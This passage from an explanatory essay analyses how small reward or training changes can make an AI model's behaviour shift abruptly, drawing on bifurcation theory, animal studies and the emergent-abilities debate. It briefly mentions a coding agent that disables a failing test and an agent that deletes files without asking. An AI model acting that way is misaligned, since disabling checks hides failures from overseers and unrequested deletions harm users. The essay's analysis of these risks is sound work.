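total variation distance ≤ δ/(2α(1 − γ)).

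The distance shrinks to zero with δ, so for any fixed α above zero the worst that can happen is a steep slope.

However, the guarantee is weak at common settings. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the bound is 500δ. Two policies can differ by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative once the reward changes by 0.002 per token. To guarantee that no probability moves by more than one percentage point, a developer would have to keep the change below 0.00002 per token.

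The bound is weak mostly because it allows the reward to change at every step of a long task. For the single decision in the example, γ is effectively zero, and the bound allows a shift of 4 percentage points when w changes by 0.01. The actual shift near the tie is about 3.1 points. The bound is also tighter when the grader scores only finished responses. The same reasoning then gives δ/(2α) for each token, or 5δ at α = 0.1.

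The next table gives the probability of each response in the example under a softmax policy.

| w | Refuse (α = 0.1) | Partial help (α = 0.1) | Comply (α = 0.1) | Comply (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 22% | 27% | about 0% |
| 0.43 | 41% | 23% | 36% | under 0.001% |
| 0.4375 | 38% | 23% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.445 | 36% | 23% | 41% | over 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 21% | 58% | about 100% |

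At a temperature of 0.1, behavior changes only gradually as w passes 0.4375. The model gives partial help almost a quarter of the time, although partial help is never the best response. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability of complying climbs from 10% to 90% as w rises by 0.0027, so sampling w in steps of 0.01 would make this slope look like a jump.

Smoothing the policy lowers its average total. At w = 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the average is 0.56, compared with 0.60 for a model that always complies. Xu adds that a more random policy gives less decisive answers and may sometimes fabricate content if the reward penalises fabrication too lightly.

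Developers of language models more often use a different term in the reward, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known formula for the best policy under this penalty:

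π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Here y is a whole response, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty. If two responses earn equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so the response that model favoured remains more likely, as Xu also observes. When rewards differ, the odds change exponentially with the difference divided by β. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that such a weak penalty leaves effectively one solution.

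The penalty can also move the threshold. Suppose the reference model refuses the borderline request nine times for every time it complies, leaving partial help aside. Complying and refusing then become equally likely at a w of about 0.575 with β = 0.1, and at about 0.439, close to the original tie, with β = 0.001. Here, a strong penalty makes the change more gradual and shifts it to a higher w, while a weak penalty has little effect.

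Training can make tied options look less evenly matched than they are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies trained to maximise expected reward often settle on a few outcomes even when others are about as good.

### Experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model

Xu also extends the theory to models trained with several reward models, which are networks that score responses. The assumption is that the model acts on an effective reward,

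R_eff(s, a) = w₁(s)R₁(s, a) + w₂(s)R₂(s, a) + …,

where the weights depend on the situation and add up to 1. Changing any one reward model by δ changes the effective reward by at most δ, so the theorems about ties and entropy carry over. Changing a weight also changes the effective reward, as in the helpfulness example. But Xu's proofs for several rewards hold the weights fixed while the reward models change. Xu notes that if the weights themselves depended on the reward models, the results would no longer follow. Nor does Xu show that language models combine rewards internally in this way. The formula is a convenient assumption.

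To test the idea, Xu trained three versions of a model that handles images and text, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Model 1 was the baseline. Model 2 used the same data in the same proportions but a slightly modified safety reward model. Model 3 used the same reward models as Model 1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training distribution. Xu concludes that a small change in reward or data can substantially shift the final policy.

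Xu doesn't state how much the safety reward model's scores changed, so we can't say whether the shift in behavior was out of proportion to the change in scores. A modest edit to a reward model can alter its scores greatly on a few kinds of prompt, and δ in the theorems is the largest change anywhere, not the average. If the changes were small, developers should be worried, because they make adjustments like these all the time.

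Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the difference. Reinforcement learning involves random sampling, so two runs with the same rewards and data can produce different models. Xu acknowledges that such variation is common and suggests that training noise may push a policy from one tied option to another, but reports no repeat runs of any of the three models. Xu does say that two software frameworks gave comparable training curves and final performance. This is some evidence that run-to-run variation is not the whole explanation, but it is hard to weigh without figures for how much the runs vary.

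Even if a difference held up across repeat runs, that would not show that a tie caused it. Xu's theory predicts that behaviour changes most where the competing responses had nearly equal rewards, and the experiments don't check this. They also measure behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Xu recognises that the theorems concern a policy that is best in every situation, whereas a trained model has only learned from the situations it encountered. The experiments used a KL penalty of 0.001, which is weak enough for the best policy to change very steeply near a tie, so Xu's explanation is at least plausible.

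The result for Model 3 is harder to connect to the theorems. The 200 prompts were probably ones where helpfulness and safety conflicted, which is where near-ties seem most likely. But Xu attributes the result to a change in how the model weighs its rewards once those prompts were removed, and the proofs hold those weights fixed.

A more convincing test would train Models 1 and 2 several times each, then train more models on blends of the two safety reward models. If a 10% blend produced about a tenth of the difference between Models 1 and 2, the policy would be responding in proportion to the change in reward. If most of the difference appeared between two neighbouring blends, and checks showed near-ties in reward there, Xu's account would have much stronger support. Xu describes the work as primarily theoretical and says it lacks systematic empirical validation.

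## Jumps produced by feedback

At a tie, the best action depends only on the current values, so it is the same at a given reward weight whether the weight has been rising or falling. A system with feedback can behave differently because its current state affects how that state changes next. A drive that gains control may then help to maintain that control, so the system's history matters. Bifurcation theory, a branch of mathematics that Henri Poincaré named in 1885, describes how a small change in such a system can create, destroy or destabilise the states it settles into.

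### Two drives that suppress each other

Let x describe which of two drives controls a model's behaviour. If x is well above zero, the drive to help is in control, and if x is well below zero, caution is. The simplest equation for such a contest is

dx/dt = h + rx − x³.

The left side is the rate at which x changes. On the right, h is the strength of the drive to help minus the strength of caution, so it pushes x towards the stronger drive. r measures how strongly each drive suppresses the other. When r is positive, the term rx pushes x further from zero, because the leading drive weakens the other. The last term stops x from growing without limit. The equation shows what mutual suppression can do, but nobody has derived it from a language model.

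The system rests wherever dx/dt is zero. If the drives are equally strong (h = 0) and r is 1, there are three such points: −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0.1, slightly above the resting state at 0, the rate of change is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, so x moves further away from 0. At x = 1.1 it is 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, so x falls back toward 1. The resting state at 0 is therefore unstable, while those at 1 and, by symmetry, −1 are stable. In general, a resting state is stable if r − 3x², the slope of the right-hand side, is negative. The starting point here determines which of the two equally strong drives takes control, and they don't settle into a compromise.

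Now suppose that caution is in control and h slowly rises. The stable state near −1 and the unstable state near 0 move towards each other until they meet and vanish. At that point both the rate of change and its slope are zero:

h + rx − x³ = 0 and r − 3x² = 0.

The second equation gives x = ±√(r/3). Putting this into the first gives the thresholds

h = ±2r^(3/2)/(3√3),

which are ±0.385 when r is 1. Between the thresholds the system has two stable states, and outside them it has one.

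### Hysteresis

The table follows x as h rises slowly from −0.6 to 0.6 and then falls back, with r = 1.

| h | x while h rises | x while h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

As h rises, caution keeps control long after the drive to help has become stronger. Raising h from 0.38 to 0.39 then moves x from −0.63 to 1.16. A smaller step across 0.385 would have almost the same effect, so this is a jump. When h returns to 0.38, x is still 1.15, and caution regains control only when h falls below −0.385. This difference between the upward and downward thresholds is called hysteresis. For a developer, it would mean that undoing a small adjustment might not restore the old behaviour.

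The switch also takes time. Just past the threshold, dx/dt is close to zero near where the resting states vanished, so x changes slowly there. If h is 0.001 above the threshold, x takes about 75 units of time to pass through this region, compared with about 8 units if h is 0.1 above it. A test soon after the adjustment could therefore record the old behaviour. Recovery from small disturbances also slows as the threshold approaches, and some proposed warning signs are based on this slowing.

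None of this happens if r is zero or less, because the slope r − 3x² is then never positive. The right-hand side falls steadily as x grows and crosses zero exactly once, so the system has a single resting state, which moves continuously with h and doesn't depend on the past. With r = −1, moving h from −0.01 to 0.01 moves x from about −0.01 to 0.01. The response is much steeper in the borderline case r = 0, where x is the cube root of h and moving h from −0.001 to 0.001 moves x from −0.1 to 0.1. This is still a steep slope rather than a jump, because the change in x shrinks toward zero as the change in h does.

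### Folds, pitchforks and cusps

At each threshold, a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish, which mathematicians call a fold bifurcation. A different bifurcation occurs if h stays at zero while r rises through zero. The single stable state at x = 0 becomes unstable, and two new stable states appear at ±√r. This is called a pitchfork bifurcation because the curve splits into three prongs on a graph of x against r.

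In a pitchfork, the new states start at zero and move apart gradually, reaching only ±0.1 when r is 0.01, so a bifurcation doesn't always produce a jump. However, the outcome is very sensitive to small differences in strength. If r rises slowly from −1 to 1, x ends up near 1 when h is 0.001 and near −1 when h is −0.001. In a model whose drives came to suppress each other during training, a tiny early lead could determine which drive took control.

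On a graph of h against r, the two thresholds form curves that meet at a sharp point, the cusp, where r and h are both zero. Between the curves, the system has two stable states. Near the cusp this region is narrow, but the jump can still be large. Reducing r from 1 to 0.25 halves the jump in x, from 1.73 to 0.87, but reduces the distance between the thresholds to an eighth, putting them at h = ±0.048. At r = 0.25, an experiment that compared only h = −0.1 with h = 0.1 would find the large change in x but miss the hysteresis, because both values lie outside the thresholds.

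Someone who could adjust both r and h could also avoid the jump by going around the cusp. They would lower r below zero, raise h, and then raise r again. Control would pass from caution to the drive to help without an abrupt change.

### Zeeman's dog

The cusp became famous through catastrophe theory, which the mathematician René Thom began in the 1960s and Christopher Zeeman popularised in the 1970s. In *Scientific American* in 1976, Zeeman applied it to a dog driven by both fear and rage. Here x runs from cowering to attacking, provocation acts roughly like h, and stress acts like r. As provocation grows, a moderately stressed dog changes smoothly from cowed to angry. A highly stressed dog stays cowed until provocation reaches a threshold, then suddenly attacks. It remains angry even if provocation falls well below the level that triggered the attack.

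In *Nature* in 1977, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann criticised models like this one, which they thought fitted their subjects only loosely. They accused applied catastrophe theory of "incorrect reasoning, far-fetched assumptions, erroneous consequences, and exaggerated claims", and its popularity declined. The criticism is hard to dismiss in the dog's case because stress and provocation have no agreed units, so after a dog attacks, a modeller can nearly always plot them in a way that fits the model.

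The criticism applies equally to language models. The thresholds above follow from the equation, but it applies to a model only if somebody can measure h and r without first looking at where the behaviour jumped. Hysteresis is a better test for feedback than abruptness is. Ties and steep slopes also produce abrupt changes, but they don't by themselves make the threshold depend on the direction of change.

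### A robot with designed motivations

Engineers avoid the problem of loose fit when they choose the equations themselves. In *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, Reverdy and Koditschek (2017) designed a robot to keep visiting two places in turn. They model the robot as a point on a plane, with goals at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Three numbers that add up to 1 describe its motivation: m₁ for the first goal, m₂ for the second and m_U for undecided. Each goal pulls the robot towards it, and m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the pulls.

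Each goal also has a value, which represents its urgency. The value follows half the squared distance from the robot to the goal, with a lag. The motivation for the first goal then changes at the rate

dm₁/dt = Vm_U − m₁(1/V − Vm_U + σm₂),

where V is the goal's value v₁ multiplied by a gain v*. An urgent goal attracts undecided motivation, and existing motivation for the goal attracts more of it. Motivation for a goal with little urgency decays quickly. The term σm₂ makes motivation for the second goal suppress motivation for the first. The equation comes from a model of honeybee swarms choosing a nest site, in which bees committed to one site physically wrestle bees committed to another.

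When the values are fixed, σ acts much like r. Pais and colleagues had earlier found a pitchfork bifurcation as σ rises, and hysteresis as the difference in value changes. Reverdy and Koditschek built on this work by adding a second feedback loop, in which the robot's position changes the values. As the robot approaches one goal, that goal becomes less urgent and the other becomes more urgent, which corresponds to pushing h back and forth.

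At a low gain, the second loop doesn't make the robot alternate, and it stops halfway between the goals, a state they call deadlock. They prove that when σ = 8 and the values follow distance without lag, deadlock becomes unstable once the gain v* exceeds about 10.9, and the robot begins to swing between the goals. This is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a resting state gives way to a repeating cycle. The proof covers any σ above 6. For values with a small lag, their theorem about stable cycles depends on a conjecture they checked only numerically. In their simulations, lag could lower the gain needed for alternation, and with a lag of 0.3, a gain of 2.5 was enough.

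The swings start small and widen as the gain rises, so crossing this threshold doesn't cause a jump either. With a larger σ, the cycle becomes a slow drift followed by a fast switch, as if h were drifting slowly past one fold and then the other. Later papers extend the approach. Reverdy (2020), in *Dynamical, value-based decision making among N options*, constructs equations for more than two options, and *Multi-Agent Recurrent Rendezvous Using Drive-Based Motivation* (2021) derives a critical parameter value at which a group of agents escapes deadlock.

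These results show that competing motivations with feedback can have exact thresholds. They leave open whether a trained network has any, because training determines the network's equations and nobody builds in suppression between its drives.

### Mounting and attack in mice

Experiments on animals are closer to the case of a trained network, since researchers did not design the brain. In *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons*, Lee and colleagues (2014) stimulated neurons with an oestrogen receptor in the VMHvl, a small part of the hypothalamus. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that light from an implanted optical fibre can activate them. Weak stimulation made male mice sniff and mount other mice of either sex, while stronger stimulation made them attack. By gradually increasing the light, the team could switch a single animal from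 mounting to attack within one encounter.

The change was not perfectly sharp. Falkner and Lin (2014) report in *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* that moderate stimulation produced a mixture of the two behaviours, with mounting first and attack later. Stimulated females mounted but did not attack. A more direct test for feedback would be to raise the light intensity until the mouse attacked and then lower it. If attack continued at an intensity that had previously produced only mounting, that would suggest hysteresis, although the mouse's opponent would also have to behave the same way both times, which is difficult to arrange after a fight.

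A simpler explanation, which needs no feedback, is that strong light may activate neurons for attack that weak light leaves silent. Lee and colleagues found that brighter light increased both the number of active neurons and the average activity of each. Falkner and Lin point out that nobody had yet recorded whether the same neurons in this group take part in both natural mating and natural fighting. In earlier recordings from the VMHvl as a whole, activity rose when males went from investigating another male to attacking him, but fell when they went from investigating a female to mounting her. This makes it doubtful that natural mounting comes from just a weaker form of the activity behind attack.

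It is also unclear whether Lee and colleagues' experiment involved two drives. Caltech's *Love and Hate in the Mouse Brain* describes a 2020 study by Tomomi Karigo and colleagues, from the same laboratory, which distinguished two kinds of mounting. Males produce ultrasonic songs when they mount females but not when they mount males, and mounting another male usually leads to a fight. Stimulating the VMHvl of a male that was with a female made him stop singing and mount her aggressively. Stimulating another region, the MPOA, made males stop fighting other males and start singing and trying to mate with them. The mounting that Lee and colleagues produced with weak light may therefore have been mild aggression. If so, their experiment mostly shows one drive getting stronger, and the opposite effects of the two regions are better evidence of a contest between drives.

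Aggression might vary continuously rather than switch between two separate stable states. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* describes a system that could work this way. A line attractor is a continuous row of resting states, so activity can stay at any level along it. Such a system retains the effects of past activity, but its aggressiveness could rise in small steps.

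### Switching between food and water

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, studied a conflict that clearly involves two drives. They kept 15 mice short of both food and water and placed each in front of two spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. On two-thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse received whichever it licked for first. On the rest, a different odour signalled that neither was available. Over 22 sessions, the mice made hundreds of choices until they were full.

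Hungry and thirsty mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, over 90% of choices repeated the previous one. Run lengths fitted a constant 6% chance of ending at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. The previous choice predicted the next one better than the balance of needs did. The data did not match what would be expected if the mice had satisfied one need completely before turning to the other, served the greater need and alternated regularly once the two were equal, or chosen at random.

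Every mouse switched abruptly, but averaging across trials hides this. The overall probability of choosing water rose roughly in a straight line as thirst grew relative to hunger, which makes the change in behaviour look gradual.

To find out what caused the switches, the team recorded from many brain regions in seven mice. In the second before the odour, when the mouse could not know which odour was coming, about 20% of neurons carried information about its next choice. The neurons' combined activity stayed on the food side or the water side through a run and crossed over quickly at a switch.

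Richman and colleagues model this activity as a point that moves randomly on a landscape with separate wells for food, water and other needs. Greater hunger deepens the food well, and eating makes it shallower. The point usually stays in one well, but random movement sometimes carries it over the ridge into another. The model reproduced the run lengths and several other patterns in the data. It also correctly implied that neural activity predicts the next choice less well just before a switch, when the point is near the ridge. The recordings were consistent with switches driven by noise, but not with a model in which something forces each transition.

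This makes the switches abrupt in time, but they are not jumps in the sense used here. In the equation for x, a forced switch happens when h passes a fold and one stable state disappears. With noise, x can cross from one state to the other while both still exist, and the chance of crossing changes continuously with the strengths of the drives.

If the noise has strength D, r is 1 and h is small, then over a long enough time the system spends about

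1/(1 + exp(−2h/D))

of its time with the drive to help in control. This is the softmax formula with a value difference of 2h and a temperature of D, so noise turns the jump into a slope, as it does at a tie. The difference is in how long the system remembers. With equal drives and D = 0.05, it takes about 660 units of time on average to cross from one state to the other. Halving the noise makes that about 98,000. A tester who waited for a few thousand units would therefore see no hysteresis in the first case and clear hysteresis in the second.

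Richman and colleagues also used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time, doing so 69 times in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Sometimes the mouse switched to water, and sometimes it kept eating. When it switched, it kept drinking for at least ten seconds after the light went off. A temporary change in the strength of a drive can therefore affect behavior after the change has ended.

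These drives are largely innate. The mice had to learn what the odours and spouts meant, but they did not have to learn to be hungry or thirsty. Caltech's announcement of the work by Lee and colleagues describes mating and aggression as innate too. Evolution may have favoured circuits that stop an animal from dithering between food and water. Whether gradient-based training gives a network similar circuits depends partly on whether the network has feedback at all.

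### Where AI systems have feedback

Feedback requires information to carry over from one step to the next. AI systems can store it in several places, and the remedy for a stuck system depends on where it is kept.

| Process | What carries over | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Nothing | Not needed |
| Recurrent network | Its internal state | Reset the state |
| Text generation | The text so far | Start a new conversation |
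| Agent in an environment | The effects of its past actions | Restore the environment |
| Training | The network's weights | Return to a saved checkpoint |

A forward pass is one run of a network from its input to its output scores. In a standard language model it is a fixed sequence of continuous operations, so the scores can change steeply, but a small enough change in the weights or activations causes only a small change in them. Networks that send each token to a few of many specialised parts are an exception, because the selection can change abruptly when parts are tied.

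The slope can still be very steep. Suppose each layer of a network carried out one step of the equation above, adding 0.1 × (h + x − x³) to x, and x always started at 0. An h of 0.001 would give an x of about 0.12 after 50 layers and about 1 after 100 layers. An h of −0.001 would give about −1 after 100 layers. A developer might well call that a jump. But because x starts at 0 on every pass, the network couldn't show hysteresis, and its threshold would always be at h = 0.

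Recurrent networks have feedback because they feed their state back into themselves at each step. Even a single unit can have two stable states. If its state s is replaced at each step by tanh(ws + h), where w is a learned weight, it has one resting state for any w between 0 and 1. For larger w, it has two stable states when h is near zero. At w = 2, the thresholds for jumping between them are h = ±0.53. The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* describes a similar effect in models of brain circuits. When the excitatory connections within a circuit exceed a certain strength, a state of sustained activity appears alongside the resting state, and a brief input can switch the circuit from one to the other. Above a higher threshold, the circuit can no longer stay at rest.

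Most current language models are not recurrent in this way, but each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next, so a refusal in the first sentence of a response makes a refusal in the second more likely. Suppose every sentence of a long response either helps or warns, and let s be the average of the sentences so far, counting help as 1 and a warning as −1. If the earlier sentences add ks to the value of helping over warning, a softmax with temperature τ gives the next sentence an expected score of tanh((Δ + ks)/2τ), where Δ is the difference in value without any earlier text. This has the same form as the recurrent unit, with w = k/2τ. When k is greater than 2τ, a response that is helpful or cautious so far tends to stay that way.

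Real responses are finite, however, and models usually choose tokens partly at random. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which change continuously, so the refusal rate can't strictly jump. But small effects can accumulate over a long response. If an adjustment shifts the probability distribution for each token by at most 0.1 percentage points in total variation distance, the chance that a 1,000-token response ends in refusal could still change by up to 63 points. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, a tiny adjustment near a tie can change which token it picks. This can produce a true jump, because everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

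An agent that acts on its surroundings has feedback even if its network has no memory. *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (2015) describes a rolling robot whose engine comes on only through feedback from the environment when the controller's gain is between about 1.23 and 1.83, so the motion depends on both the robot and its surroundings. The maze-solving mouse that Mini and colleagues studied probably has this kind of feedback too. Seeing the cheese from closer up seems to strengthen the mouse's pull towards it, so a first step towards the cheese should make the next one more likely. For the night-watchman robot, closeness weakens the pull, which is why that robot alternates instead of committing. Software agents also change their own later inputs. For example, a coding agent that disables a failing test no longer sees the failures that might have made it more careful.

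Training has feedback because a model's current behaviour affects which behaviours receive reward. This feedback alone doesn't guarantee two stable outcomes. In the formula that Reflection used for Beam, the log-odds of a behaviour change at a rate proportional to gπ(1 − π), where π is how often the behaviour occurs and g is its reward advantage. If g is fixed, its sign determines the long-run outcome, whatever the model did at first.

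Hysteresis becomes possible if g depends on π. Suppose a model gets better at asking clarifying questions the more often it asks them, so that g = g₀ + c(2π − 1) with c = 0.2. If the model rarely asked questions at first, asking would become common only if g₀ exceeded 0.2. Once common, it would disappear only if g₀ fell below −0.2. Between those values, two models trained with the same reward could end up with opposite habits.

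Slow training can look like hysteresis. With g fixed, the formula implies that a behaviour that starts at 0.1% of responses takes about nine times as long to reach half of responses as one that starts at 1%. A developer who trained a behaviour until it was very rare, then briefly reversed the reward, might see no recovery and wrongly infer hysteresis. Training for longer would distinguish the two if the behaviour still occurred often enough to receive any reward.

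## Telling a jump from a steep slope

Ties and feedback can make behaviour jump, but a sudden change on a graph of test results doesn't show that either one caused it, because scoring can make a gradual change in a model look abrupt. Averaging can also hide abrupt changes by making them look gradual.

### How gradual changes come to look abrupt

Testers often run a model at temperature zero. If the model's underlying probability of answering a borderline question rises from 49% to 51%, they see it switch completely from refusing to answering.

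Long tasks also magnify small changes. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p⁵⁰, which is 0.5% when p is 90% and 36% when p is 98%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to find the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is about 7 steps when p is 90%, 34 when it is 98% and 69 when it is 99%. Rare misbehaviour adds up in the same way. An agent with a 0.1% chance per step of deleting a file without asking does so at least once in about 5% of 50-step tasks, and one with a 2% chance does so in about 64%.

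Real steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, but its chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns. Planting errors in the record of a model's earlier answers lowered its later accuracy, although recent reasoning models resisted this effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful baseline and says long tasks tend to end either well or in complete derailment. Some of the steepness on long tasks may therefore come from earlier errors making later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues also corrected the earlier answers in the record, which removes this feedback but leaves the compounding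 of each step's own chance of error.

Pass-fail scoring has a similar effect. Suppose a judge rates responses from 0 to 10 for caution, and a response passes if it scores above 7. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, raising their average from 6.5 to 7.5 raises the pass rate from 16% to 84%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which the scores have no spread and the pass rate jumps from 0% to 100% as they rise smoothly past the pass mark.

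### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these abilities seemed sudden only because of the metric. If the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size, the probability of passing a test that requires L correct tokens is that probability to the power L, as in the 50-step task.

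They checked this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on longer answers rose sharply with model size when an answer counted only if every digit was right. When they counted the errors in the same answers, the models improved smoothly. Adding test questions also showed that small models which had seemed to fail completely were slightly better than chance. Small tests can easily miss this, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting all the answers wrong on a test of 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other requiring the model to rank the right option first.

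Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every sudden ability is an artefact, and later work suggests that some are not. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that modular arithmetic and some other tasks still look discontinuous under other metrics. It adds that the statistic Schaeffer's group used to search for sudden rises would miss the jump in a model family that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

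*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots performance against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed at about 25% until the loss fell to roughly 2.2, then rose gradually. The probability that models gave to the correct option followed the same pattern, so pass-fail scoring can't fully explain the threshold. Because the rise was gradual, the curve has a kink at 2.2, where its slope changes, rather than a jump in the sense used here.

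*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden changes but not all. The choice of metric is still the first thing to check. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), likelihood-based metrics made results on five common benchmarks over 80% predictable from experiments with 0.01% of the target computing power.

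For safety, the pass-fail result may matter most, because a deleted file is gone however close the agent came to asking first. The underlying probabilities still help explain the change and may give advance warning of it.

### How averaging hides jumps

Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a sharp threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between w = 0.3 and w = 0.6. Raising w by 0.01 within this range switches about 33 prompts from refusal to answer, so the overall refusal rate falls by 3.3 percentage points. The rate would fall by the same amount if the model became 3.3 percentage points less likely to refuse each prompt. A separate curve for each prompt shows which happened. A developer would want to know, because the 33 prompts might all concern the same dangerous subject.

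Psychologists have known for decades that averaging across individuals can make sudden learning look gradual. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's warning that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. If people suddenly discover a rule at different times, the group's average performance improves gradually. *Slow or sudden* makes the same point about laboratory animals.

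When a language model is trained, many breakthroughs at different times can add up to a smooth average loss. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped training examples by how the loss on each one changed over time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this separated the digit positions. Splitting each example's loss according to the direction in which the model's weights were moving also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit.

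Averaging over responses can mislead too. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines a steering threshold as the steering strength at which a judge's scores for the responses average 30 out of 100. Individual responses tend to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so an average of 30 reflects a mixture of the two rather than a typical response.

Less often, averaging makes a gradual change look abrupt. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance on easy and hard questions at first moved in opposite directions as models grew. The two trends roughly cancelled, so average performance stayed flat, then rose sharply once performance on both groups was improving.

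### Log-probabilities and finer grids

A tester who suspects a scoring artefact can replace pass-fail results with log-probabilities. In the earlier example of a borderline request, the log-odds of complying rather than refusing under a softmax are (1.6w − 0.7)/τ. This is a straight line in w that crosses zero at w = 0.4375, where the most likely output switches. If feedback had carried the model from one stable state to another, the log-odds would jump too. The method is harder to apply to long responses, because a refusal can take many forms and the probability of one opening word covers only some of them. The tester can instead estimate the compliance rate by sampling. A thousand responses give a rate near 50% to within about 3 percentage points.

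A finer grid around the threshold can distinguish a jump from a steep slope if the slope is wide enough to detect. In the same example with a temperature of 0.001, the largest change in compliance between neighbouring points is nearly 100 percentage points when w rises in steps of 0.01, about 38 in steps of 0.001 and about 4 in steps of 0.0001. For a greedy policy, the largest change is 100 points at all three step sizes. No finite grid can prove that a jump exists, because a narrower slope could fit between two neighbouring points. Theory can sometimes show whether the change is continuous. For example, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that average behaviour changes continuously with steering strength in its theoretical model.

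Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, argue that a steep curve from a system of one size is not enough evidence for a phase transition. They studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Their networks learned addition on a clock face with p hours, and the control parameter was the share of all possible sums in the training data. With 50 runs per setting, the change in the networks' internal representations became sharper as the system size p grew, as expected in a phase transition. Results on a coarse grid leaned towards a continuous transition. A finer grid with larger values of p gave one sign of a discontinuous transition, but the runs did not form two clusters, so Bi and colleagues leave open which kind it is.

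### Repeated runs and clusters

Researchers who train only one model per setting can mistake random variation between runs for a threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the final layers of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values and retrained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the models did not produce valid answers. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around that level or higher. With one run per mixture, a researcher might have placed the threshold on either side of 10%, depending on luck. In a separate experiment on addition, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, even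 where the most common result jumped.

Another of their experiments is closer to a contest between drives. The training data allowed two rules for turning statements into questions, one based on grammar and the other on word order. When 10% of the other sentences favoured the grammatical rule, some runs followed it most of the time and others never did. Even when all of those sentences favoured it, some runs learned the word-order rule.

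Clusters can be artefacts. If a model can only answer or refuse, its single responses always fall into two groups, so it is more informative to compare the answer rates of separate runs. But those rates can form two clusters even when the log-odds of answering form only one. For example, if the log-odds vary between runs in a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, 46% of runs have answer rates below 10% or above 90%, and only 11% have rates between 40% and 60%. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by checking a continuous measure, the loss on the correct answers. With 10% questions, the results still had more than one cluster (p < 0.001).

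### Sweeps up and down

A tester can check for hysteresis by raising the control parameter and then lowering it again. *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* did this with stress in a simulated network of symptoms. When the symptoms affected one another weakly, they rose and fell smoothly with stress. With stronger connections, two separate tipping points appeared.

During the sweep, the tester has to carry the system's state over from one setting to the next. Training a fresh model at each reward weight, or starting a new conversation at each steering strength, would reset that state. The tester also has to wait at each setting until behaviour settles.

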